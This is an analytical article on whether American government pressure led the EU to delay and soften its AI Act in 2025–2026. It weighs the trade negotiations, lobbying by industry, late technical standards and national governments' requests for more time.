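# Did US pressure force the EU to weaken or delay its AI Act?

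## What the claim says and what changed in the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages over several years. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed postponing the duties for "high-risk" AI, the largest block still to come. The postponement became law in July 2026, six days before most of those duties would have begun.

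Many reports and campaigners attribute the changes to the AI Act to American pressure. They say the Trump administration pushed the EU into retreating from its own law, beginning with Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025. Others blame American companies. When negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech".

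The EU delayed a large part of the Act and softened some of its requirements, but the evidence does not show that the US forced it to. American pressure may well have contributed, but the EU also had its own reasons, and it did not change the dates for the rules that most directly affect American AI developers.

### The AI Act in brief

The Act sorts AI into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight such bans took effect in February 2025.

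The next level is high-risk systems, which firms may sell only if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. These systems fall into two groups, named after the annexes that list them. Annex III covers sensitive uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers. Annex I covers AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The level below high-risk carries transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's maker must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining systems face few obligations or none.

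The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the broadly capable models behind products like ChatGPT. Their makers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

The original timetable is in Article 113 of the Act, reprinted in the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). The general starting date was 2 August 2026. The bans applied earlier, from 2 February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI applied from 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose AI until the general starting date. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products came last, on 2 August 2027. Some later summaries get this last date wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, for example, gives August 2026 for all high-risk AI, which makes the delay for products look twice as long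 as it is.

Changing any of these dates requires a new law, which only the Commission can propose. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can then amend the proposal and must agree on a single text. An outside power that wants to change the Act therefore has to get the Commission to propose the change, and then needs Parliament and the Council to agree to it.

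### What the Commission proposed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. An "omnibus" is Brussels jargon for a bill that amends many provisions at once. The proposal's main measure became known as "stop-the-clock". Firms were meant to show that their high-risk systems comply by using harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from European standards bodies. Because those standards were late, the Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to when the standards, or other help such as official guidelines, became available.

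*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, explains how this would have worked. The Commission would issue a decision confirming that the tools were available. The duties would apply six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for Annex I systems, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, even without a decision. Most headlines reported these latest possible dates. The duties could have started earlier. For example, if the Commission had confirmed in December 2026 that the tools were available, employers using AI to screen applicants would have faced the new duties from June 2027.

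The rest of the bill got less attention, though some of it cut deeper. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed, among other things:

- to lift the duty on firms to ensure that their staff understand AI ("AI literacy") and have the Commission and national governments promote such training instead;
- to delete the duty to register a system in a public EU database when it falls in a high-risk area but its provider has concluded that it poses no high risk;
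- to give makers of generative AI already on the market six more months to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that machines can read;
- to put the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, in charge of systems that run on their maker's own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines;
- to extend the lighter paperwork for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and let more firms process sensitive personal data in order to find and correct bias.

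The literacy change would save businesses more than the postponement of the high-risk rules, according to Commission estimates reported by Niestadt. Of up to €429.5 million a year in administrative savings from the bill, the literacy change accounted for €222.75 million and the new high-risk timetable for between €68 million and €204 million.

### What Parliament and the Council adopted

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 after nine hours of talks. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

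The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union dropped the conditional mechanism. Under their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk duties start on the latest dates the Commission had proposed. This gave firms certainty but ruled out an earlier start.

| Duty | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | No change | No change |
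| GPAI rules | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after tools are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after tools are ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI output: systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
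| Marking AI output: newer systems | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
| Ban on "nudifier" systems and AI-made child abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay is sixteen months for Annex III and twelve for Annex I. The Act's general starting date did not change, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in its *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), so the Commission's power to fine GPAI makers began on schedule in August 2026. Most transparency duties began then too. The law firm Goodwin warned technology companies in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that these duties now apply to them whether or not their systems count as high-risk.

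The legislators were stricter than the Commission on several points. They kept a weaker version of the literacy duty for firms, under which companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. They kept the registration duty but shortened the form. They also cut the extra time for marking AI output from six months to four.

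They also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. From December 2026 nobody may market an AI system whose purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Reuters described the ban on sexual images as a response to content from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's American company xAI, even though critics call the law a surrender to American technology firms.

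The changes also strengthened the AI Office. It can now inspect company premises in the EU, demand access to AI systems, and fine the companies it supervises. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. National authorities still supervise some fields, including policing, border control and the courts.

In other areas, the legislators went further than the Commission in loosening the Act. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, on condition that the Commission writes equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that AI which only adds convenience or improves performance no longer makes a product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people. The Commission can now lift duties in the Act that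 overlap with other product laws, where those laws already give equal protection.

### What the claim runs together

"The US made Europe weaken and delay its AI rules" contains several claims, and evidence for one of them often gets used for another.

Most of the change is delay, since the core requirements for high-risk systems remain in the Act almost word for word. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, complains of this in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calling the changes "more cosmetic than real". The European consumer organisation BEUC, by contrast, said the Commission's proposal went far beyond targeted modification. Raposo seems closer to the truth about the adopted text, with one large qualification. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start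 date exempts more systems. Under the old timetable, a hiring tool launched in March 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Under the new one, a private employer can keep using it unchanged without the high-risk duties ever applying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For some products the delay therefore works as a permanent exemption, though how much this matters depends on how often software changes "significantly".

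The US government and US companies are also different actors, even when they want the same thing, so claims that Trump got what he wanted and that Big Tech did need separate proof. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include large American technology firms, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the final law uses both. It also asked for another six months on the marking of AI output, but the final law allowed two months less than was already on offer. Neither result is strong evidence about the White House's influence. European companies lobbied and benefited too. Reuters traces the machinery exemption to calls from businesses such as Germany's Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

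The claim also covers only the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI came out on the same day as a second bill on data and cybersecurity rules. Baker Botts' *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* explains that the second bill would make it easier to train AI models on personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. This could be worth a great deal to American AI developers, but it would not change the AI Act. Similarly, an American threat over fines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is evidence about the AI Act only if something connects the two.

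### Three readings of the claim

With those distinctions in place, the claim that US government pressure changed the AI Act can mean three things.

The strongest reading is that US pressure forced the change, and that without it the high-risk duties would have begun in August 2026. Supporting this reading would require evidence that the Commission meant to keep the original date until the pressure came, and documents or testimony linking its change of mind to Washington. It would also require showing that the European causes were too weak to produce a delay by themselves, which is the hardest condition to meet. If the standards were missing and European governments and firms wanted more time anyway, the reading fails, however heavy the pressure was. The reading also has to account for the Council and for 423 members of Parliament, who rewrote much of the bill before they passed it.

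A more modest claim is that US pressure contributed, perhaps by bringing the proposal forward, lengthening the delay, or shaping a particular clause. The best evidence for this would be a provision that Washington requested and no important European group did, or a change in the Commission's position that followed an American threat and that the state of the standards cannot explain. Credible accounts from people involved in the decisions would also count. A match between an American request and the final text is weaker evidence, because European industry often asked for the same thing.

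The pressure may also have merely *coincided* with the change. For that to be true, European causes would have to explain both the timing and the content, and the Commission would have to have been heading towards a delay already for its own reasons. In the law's preamble, Parliament and the Council blame late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and they do not mention the United States. That omission fits all three readings about equally well, because legislators would be unlikely to write into a preamble that a foreign government had pressured them. The record is also thinner than usual because the Commission prepared no separate impact assessment, the document in which it normally compares its options. No published assessment therefore compares the delay with the alternatives. The Commission's reason was that the amendments were "technical in nature", an argument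 that Niestadt notes not everyone accepted.

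## The case that US pressure moved the Commission

The argument that US pressure moved the Commission rests more on the sequence of events than on any one document. In February 2025 the Trump administration publicly attacked European technology rules. Over the summer it pressed for changes to EU digital law while the two sides negotiated tariffs. In early November a senior EU official said that the EU had been in contact with the administration about adjusting the AI Act, and twelve days later the Commission proposed delaying it. The Commission had drafted the Act and defended it for years, and US pressure is an obvious possible explanation for its change of position.

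### Vance's speech in Paris

The sequence starts with Vance's speech on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, an international conference that France hosted with India (full transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). Vance said that "excessive regulation" of AI could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and he asked "our European friends, in particular" to look at the technology with optimism. He then turned to reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said that America "cannot and will not accept that".

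Vance criticized two European laws by name, saying that the Digital Services Act polices "so-called misinformation" and that the GDPR burdens small firms with legal costs. He never mentioned the AI Act, although its first bans had taken effect nine days earlier. His warning about tightening the screws concerned measures governments were still considering, and he attached no penalty to it. He invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations".

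Vance's list of grievances left out the AI Act, so his speech is good evidence of general hostility to European regulation but poor evidence of a demand to delay this law. Later reports nonetheless linked the speech to the Act. Nolan (2025), in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*, described it as a rebuke to European efforts "including the AI Act". That is a fair guess at what the audience understood, since the Act is Europe's main law on the subject of the conference.

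### The AI Liability Directive

At 20:48 GMT that evening, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* that the Commission had decided that day to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a September 2022 draft law separate from the AI Act. The Act tries to prevent harm, while the directive would have helped people sue after harm had happened. A court could have ordered a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system if the claimant showed that the claim was plausible. If the company had broken certain duties, the court would have presumed under some conditions that the breach led to the harm, unless the company proved otherwise. These rules would have made it much easier, for example, for a job applicant to bring a case over suspected discrimination by hiring software.

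The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive after criticism from the US Vice President. The news outlet Euractiv read the withdrawal partly as a way to "show goodwill to the new US administration", in a passage that appears in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive following criticism from US Vice President*. The decision also appeared hasty. Nannini (2025) reports in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the directive, had published a timetable for it running into 2026 only three weeks earlier. Nannini adds that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, was publicly defending the directive on the day his colleagues dropped it.

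The withdrawal also mattered for the AI Act. In April 2025 Voss and another member, Brando Benifei, reminded the Commission that negotiators had left safeguards out of the Act on the promise that the directive would provide them.

The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the directive was "no foreseeable agreement", according to the annex to its 2025 work programme, as reported by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. The directive's history supports this. Nannini recounts that several governments objected that their courts had no comparable procedure for disclosing evidence. France led the opposition and was calling the proposal unjustified by October 2024, a month before Trump won the American election. Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations. In January 2025, a draft opinion in Parliament's internal market committee recommended rejecting the directive because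 it overlapped with other rules. The legal scholar Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision but notes that the directive's prospects had not looked good before the summit.

A speech given that same morning is also unlikely to have prompted an entry in an annual work programme. It is more plausible that the Commission already knew the new administration's views and acted on them in advance. But Voss, the directive's most prominent defender, told IAPP that the explanation was probably "pressure from industry lobbyists".

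According to Bertuzzi, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, had pushed hard for the withdrawal. She told the Financial Times that week that the EU was cutting rules to become more competitive and that this was not "dependent on the US". The trade publication Telecoms.com relayed the interview in *Europe relaxes AI regulation in bid to keep up* (2025) and called it unlikely that the new American strategy had played no part.

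Virkkunen's denial deserves little weight either way. Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, point out that admitting to American coercion would hurt the EU's pride and its credibility as an independent regulator, so she had reason to deny it whether or not it was true. The governments' objections from 2024 are better evidence because they were not answers to a question about Trump. Mügge and Saari conclude that the directive failed because the Commission could not gather enough support for it.

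### Tariffs and Ukraine

Trade gave Washington leverage that the speech lacked. In spring 2025 the US Trade Representative published an annual report on foreign trade barriers. NetChoice (2025), a technology industry group, welcomed its criticism of the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that a later edition also listed the AI Act. The US government had therefore put the Act on an official list of complaints while threatening Europe with tariffs.

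In July 2025 the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, listed a weaker AI Act among Trump's apparent demands, along with changes to the Digital Services Act and an end to digital taxes and the Digital Markets Act. It also thought the main obstacle to a trade deal was that American demands were unclear. That weakens the claim that Washington forced a particular change, since the Commission could not easily have complied with an unclear demand.

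Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached an outline deal in Scotland in late July. The Commission said afterwards that it would keep enforcing its digital laws, including the AI Act, according to heise online's *EU-US customs deal*. The two sides took almost another month to put the deal in writing. According to Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025), the wording on digital rules was one obstacle, because the US wanted to keep open the possibility of concessions on the Digital Services Act. Trump did not plan to lower tariffs on European cars until the two sides had a text, so the dispute over digital rules helped delay tariff relief for European carmakers.

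The European Commission published the text on 21 August as the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). None of its nineteen points mentions the AI Act, the Digital Services Act or the DMA. It mentions AI only once, where the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The two sides commit to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" and make two specific promises under that heading: the EU will not introduce network usage fees, which would make large websites pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate, and neither side will charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

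The statement is much more explicit about other EU laws. The EU promised to address American concerns about its deforestation law and to make its carbon border charge more flexible for importers. It also promised to propose changes to specific provisions of its directive on how companies police their supply chains. On cars, the US promised lower tariffs from the first day of the month in which the EU introduced a bill cutting its own tariffs. The negotiators were therefore able to write down a bargain over European legislation when they had one, but the statement contains no such bargain about the AI Act.

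Someone who suspects a private deal can reply that the Commission had every reason to keep it off paper. In a Q&A quoted by the news site PYMNTS, the Commission said the statement contained no "commitment on EU digital regulations". It added that changes to the DMA and the Digital Services Act had not been on the table, but didn't mention the AI Act in that sentence. The July promise to keep enforcing the AI Act also left room for a new law that postponed parts of it. These gaps leave open the possibility of a private deal but are not evidence that one existed.

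The threats continued after the joint statement, which the German Marshall Fund (2025) stressed was not legally binding. Four days later Trump said he would put additional tariffs on every country with digital taxes, legislation or regulations, according to Reuters' *EU rejects Trump's claim of unfair digital rules targeting US tech*. The Commission rejected his criticism the next day. The EU could still lose its tariff deal while Commission officials were preparing the omnibus that autumn.

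The Commission also had to consider Ukraine. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times story, reports that Brussels had accepted the August deal partly because it feared Trump would cut off intelligence or weapons to Ukraine, and that EU officials remained wary of provoking the White House. Mügge and Saari describe a similar weakness in technology, since much of Europe runs on American software. They ask what would happen if Trump blocked security updates for European computers until Brussels did as he wished.

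This may be the best version of the case for American influence, because it doesn't require any threat about the AI Act. Officials who fear for Ukraine may concede before anyone asks them to. It is also the hardest version to test, since such caution leaves few records. This fear should have had the most effect on the Digital Services Act and the DMA, which angered Washington more, yet those were the two laws the Commission publicly refused to bargain over. Fear of Trump may have made delaying the AI Act more attractive, but it did not determine EU digital policy by itself.

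### What "engaging" means

On 7 November 2025, twelve days before the Commission published its proposal, the Financial Times reported that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about possible changes to the Act and other digital laws, as part of its wider simplification effort. The newspaper's source was an unnamed senior EU official, whose account is the closest thing the case has to inside testimony.

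If the official was right, the US and the EU discussed changes to the AI Act before the Commission proposed any. That would be more specific evidence of US pressure than Vance's speech or the joint statement, neither of which mentions the Act. It would also be hard to argue that the Commission ignored Washington entirely when it drew up the omnibus.

"Engaging" is the only word the newspaper put in quotation marks, and diplomats use it for anything from a courtesy briefing to hard bargaining. The newspaper did not report who asked for the contacts, what the Americans wanted, or whether the Commission changed its draft as a result. Governments routinely contact trading partners about laws that affect their own companies, and the administration had already objected to the Code of Practice by letter. The official also described the contacts as part of a simplification effort, which could mean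 that the Commission decided to simplify before it talked to Washington.

A later remark suggests that the contacts may have been limited. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that his government was having discussions with the Commission on the DMA "really for the first time ever". ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes him in its argument for a trade investigation of that law. The DMA had been a bigger American complaint than the AI Act. If the "other digital regulations" of November 2025 included the DMA, Greer did not count those contacts as discussions.

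The newspaper also reported that the pressure came from European groups as well as from big technology companies and the US government. Nolan's Fortune article of the same day takes the official's remark from the Financial Times, so it does not independently confirm it. The article adds an on-the-record statement from a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who said that "various options are being considered" and that nothing had been decided. He neither confirmed nor denied the contacts with Washington.

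Comparing the leaked draft with the published proposal gives a small test of whether US pressure influenced the Commission in the final days. The draft had a one-year grace period for high-risk AI, and the Commission then proposed a delay of up to sixteen months for sensitive uses such as hiring. The draft also had a one-year pause for generative AI already on the market, which the Commission cut to six months for marking output. American companies make most of the leading generative systems sold in Europe, so last-minute US pressure should have lengthened that pause. The comparison cannot rule out influence earlier in the year.

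### The comparison with lobbying papers

In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, published the most detailed attempt to trace the omnibus to its sources, *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). The report compares the Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act and privacy law, one by one, with passages from the position papers of large technology companies and their trade associations. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026), seven of eight major changes closely matched what the industry had asked for.

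Three of the changes concern the AI Act. The requests came from companies and from associations with large American members: CCIA Europe, DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI).

| Subject | What the industry asked for | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public registration of systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk | Dot Europe: drop it. DigitalEurope: abolish all mandatory registration | Drop it |
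| Start of the high-risk duties | CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards or similar help are available. Meta: pause the Act | 6 or 12 months after the help is available, with a latest date |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Google and ITI: extend it to all AI systems and general-purpose models | Extend it beyond high-risk systems |

On the first match, the Commission proposed almost exactly what Dot Europe wanted. On the delay, it proposed tying the start date to the standards, as requested, but it offered only half the requested time for sensitive uses and added latest possible start dates that neither association had requested. Meta wanted a pause long enough to rewrite the law and did not get one. The campaigners have good evidence that the Commission's proposal suited large technology companies.

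However, the match does not show that the companies influenced the Commission. Both could have reached the same idea separately, because the standards were late and waiting for them was an obvious remedy. The timing also weakens the campaigners' case. Their quotations on the AI Act come from responses to a consultation on simplifying digital rules, which the Commission opened in September 2025. Those responses may have shaped the details, but they cannot explain why the Commission had raised the subject, though earlier lobbying might.

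The method also makes matches easy to find. The groups compared the proposal mainly with the wishes of large technology companies and did not test how well it matched what European manufacturers or governments wanted, though some of them were also calling for a pause. Nor did they count the industry requests that the Commission turned down. Seven requests granted out of a hundred would look very different from seven out of ten. The groups do credit other lobbyists where they see their influence. For example, they think insurers were mainly responsible for a proposed change to the privacy rules on automated decisions, even though technology companies would also benefit.

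Their evidence about the US government is much weaker. They write that a year-long campaign by "the Trump administration and Big Tech" to delay the Act "has clearly paid off", and that the administration backed the industry's demand for a delay. But the papers they quote on the AI Act all come from companies and trade associations, and they quote no American official asking for any of the three changes. They also report that the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in the EU rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, but this too is evidence about companies.

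The administration and the companies often wanted the same things. The Centre for European Reform observed that Trump treats American technology firms as national champions when foreign governments regulate them, even though many of his appointees are hostile to the firms. White House support may have made the companies' requests harder to refuse. To show that it did, the campaigners would need evidence that the Commission granted the companies something it would have refused without Trump's support, and a comparison of lobbying papers cannot provide that evidence.

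## The case that the causes were European

The Commission says it delayed the high-risk rules because Europe was not ready to apply them. The technical standards were late, and many governments had not appointed anyone to enforce the rules. European companies and governments also asked for more time. Most of the evidence for this account is public, and some of it predates Trump's second term.

### Draghi's report and the simplification plan

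In September 2024, two months before Trump won the US election, Mario Draghi published a report on European competitiveness for the Commission. Draghi had been Italy's prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, so the report carried unusual weight. Niestadt quotes its warning that too much regulation "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Draghi also criticized the "complexity and risk of overlaps and inconsistencies" between the AI Act and the GDPR. This criticism did not concern the Act's start dates.

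The Commission presented its response, a plan called the competitiveness compass, in January 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Draghi report*. Vance spoke in Paris the following month. The Commission's 2025 work programme, which dropped the AI Liability Directive, also promised a package of digital simplification laws for the last quarter of the year. The Commission had therefore scheduled this omnibus months before the tariff negotiations, and it kept to the schedule. This explains why a suitable bill was ready in November 2025, but not why the Commission used it to delay the AI Act.

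### The missing standards

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must use suitable data and make the system accurate and robust, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or what scores to reach. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in those details.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that standards also have a legal effect. Once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a firm following it meets the matching requirement, and a regulator who disagrees has to prove it. The duties can still apply without a standard, but the firm must then devise its own method and be ready to defend it, which costs more and carries more legal risk. Existing international standards don't solve the problem. The Commission points out that the main one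 for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has different aims from the Act's rules on quality management.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. They were due in April 2025, according to the bodies' presentation to national officials, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025). Trump returned to office 20 months into that 23-month period, so most of the delay in the standards cannot have been a response to his administration.

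In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission set a new deadline for the standards of August 2026, the month most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if CEN and CENELEC had met it, the Commission would have had to review the standards, and firms would have had no time to adapt their products. By September 2025 the two bodies expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

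In October, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the two bodies would skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives a later date, April 2027, for several of the standards.

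The reasons for the delay were mostly mundane. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an AI standards group, describes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* a committee of hundreds of experts from 35 countries. He calls it the largest anyone in the field had seen and says its members argued over working methods and who could take part. The standards bodies told governments that many of the experts were new to drafting standards and that consensus took time. Neither account mentions the US government.

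### The missing authorities

National governments were late too. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules, and a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of these appointments, found that most countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

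Progress after that was slow. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that only nine of the 27 member states had named both authorities by 17 June 2026. Twelve had made some progress, such as drafting a law, and six had named neither. Under the original timetable, most duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun less than seven weeks later. Firms in much of the EU would not have known who was supervising them, and those that needed outside certification might have struggled to find an approved body.

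The governments that asked for a delay had helped create the problem. In 2025, Czechia, Poland, Sweden, France and Germany called for a pause or supported one, and all five are among the twelve with incomplete arrangements. They may have wanted more time partly because they were late.

The Commission also had alternatives to a delay. Its *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act* notes that the Commission can start legal proceedings against governments that fail to name an authority. On standards, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2025) in April that it might offer "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies. The missing standards and authorities gave the Commission good reason to act before August 2026, but they did not force it to postpone the rules.

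### Who asked for more time

Governments formally raised the idea of a delay at a meeting of EU ministers on 6 June 2025. Poland, then chairing the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" for parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Czechia wanted a two-year delay for everything that had not yet taken effect. Germany was open to an extension, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*. Spain was more cautious. Its minister said the task was "synchronizing our clocks" rather than stopping them.

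Virkkunen told the ministers that if standards and guidelines came too late, the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". Andrews also quotes Kai Zenner, an aide to Axel Voss, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Zenner said Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. He is defending his employer's record, but if he is right, Europeans were objecting to the timetable before the Act was adopted.

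The best-known request came on 3 July, when European business leaders sent an open letter to von der Leyen and three other commissioners. Agence Europe counted nearly 50 chief executives among the signatories in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter, lists 58 signatories, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral. A few represent trade associations. The list also includes Siemens Energy, though some news reports named Siemens, which is a separate company.

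General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the initiative behind the letter, so the letter was not a purely European effort. But the firm has no role in the US government, and companies like Airbus and TotalEnergies had their own reasons to sign.

The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission later offered to delay the high-risk rules by at most sixteen months and offered no delay for the general-purpose rules. The signatories also welcomed "recent discussions" about postponing the Act, so they were adding to a demand that governments had already made.

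Draghi made a narrower request on 16 September, at a conference marking the first anniversary of his report. *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025) quotes him as saying that the first bans had "landed without major complications" and that the code of practice had clarified what model developers must do. But he thought the high-risk stage "should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks". Of the main public requests, his was the closest to what the Commission proposed two months later, since it left the bans and the rules for general-purpose models unchanged.

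On 23 October the European Council, which brings together the heads of national governments, told the Commission to "swiftly bring forward" ambitious simplification packages, including one on digital rules. This showed that the Commission had political support for changing digital law, although the Council did not ask it to delay the AI Act.

France and Germany went further. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, the French digital minister said that both governments supported a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, Brandstätter (2025) reported in *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*. Drafts of the omnibus had already leaked, so the announcement cannot have given the Commission the idea, but it suggested that the bill would have powerful backers in the Council. The summit was about digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology, so it would have been an odd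 place to endorse a concession to Washington.

European opinion was still divided. More than 50 organisations, including BEUC, had warned in July against delaying or reopening the Act.

### The Commission's stated reasons

In the memorandum accompanying its proposal, the European Commission attributes the need for changes to delays in naming national authorities and certification bodies, and to a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools. It says these problems risked raising costs for businesses and public bodies and slowing innovation. The record of missed deadlines supports the first part of this explanation.

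The economic argument is weaker. Even the Commission's highest estimate of the savings, €433 million for the whole bill, is very small for an economy of about €18 trillion. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the calculation "overly simplistic" and one-sided, and argues that other costs might outweigh the savings. It also questions whether looser rules would mainly help European firms in a market that foreign companies dominate.

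The Commission said it had not prepared an impact assessment because there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That is hard to accept, because it could have kept the dates and issued temporary guidance, or chosen a shorter delay. Its own guidelines require an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options.

Commission spokespeople also denied that Washington was making the decision. On 7 November, Regnier said the Commission was hearing concerns "from the industry and from our member states", according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). Asked about American pressure, he said the EU listens to concerns but the decision was not for a third country to make. His denial, like Virkkunen's in February, proves little, but his claim about industry and member states is more useful because the public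 record confirms it.

### From "no pause" to a delay

The Commission's change of position is harder to explain. It firmly ruled out a pause in July, when the standards were already late, but proposed one in November.

| Date in 2025 | Commission's public position | Expected date for the standards |
|---|---|---|
| April | Might offer temporary guidance | 2026 |
| 6 June | Does not rule out postponing some parts | 2026 |
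| 4 July | No pause | August 2026 |
| 22 September | No "overall moratorium" | Third or fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 7 November | Reflecting, with no decision taken | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 19 November | Proposes delaying the high-risk rules | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

In July, the day after the business leaders published their letter, Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock" and no pause, and pointed to the deadlines in the law. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) attributed the pressure for a pause to companies and several EU countries, and took his statement to cover the Act's whole timetable. But another spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for the omnibus, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The two statements are compatible if Regnier meant only that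 the Commission would apply the existing law until someone changed it. He also had a reason to sound firm, because the rules for general-purpose models were due to start in four weeks and the models' makers were asking for more time.

The September refusal was much narrower than the headlines suggested. Kroet reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* that a Commission director, Yvo Volman, had told members of Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table". But Volman avoided a question about whether that also excluded a partial pause, according to IAPP. Politico reported at the time that the Commission was considering a pause of six or twelve months for high-risk AI. The November proposal did not contradict what Volman had said.

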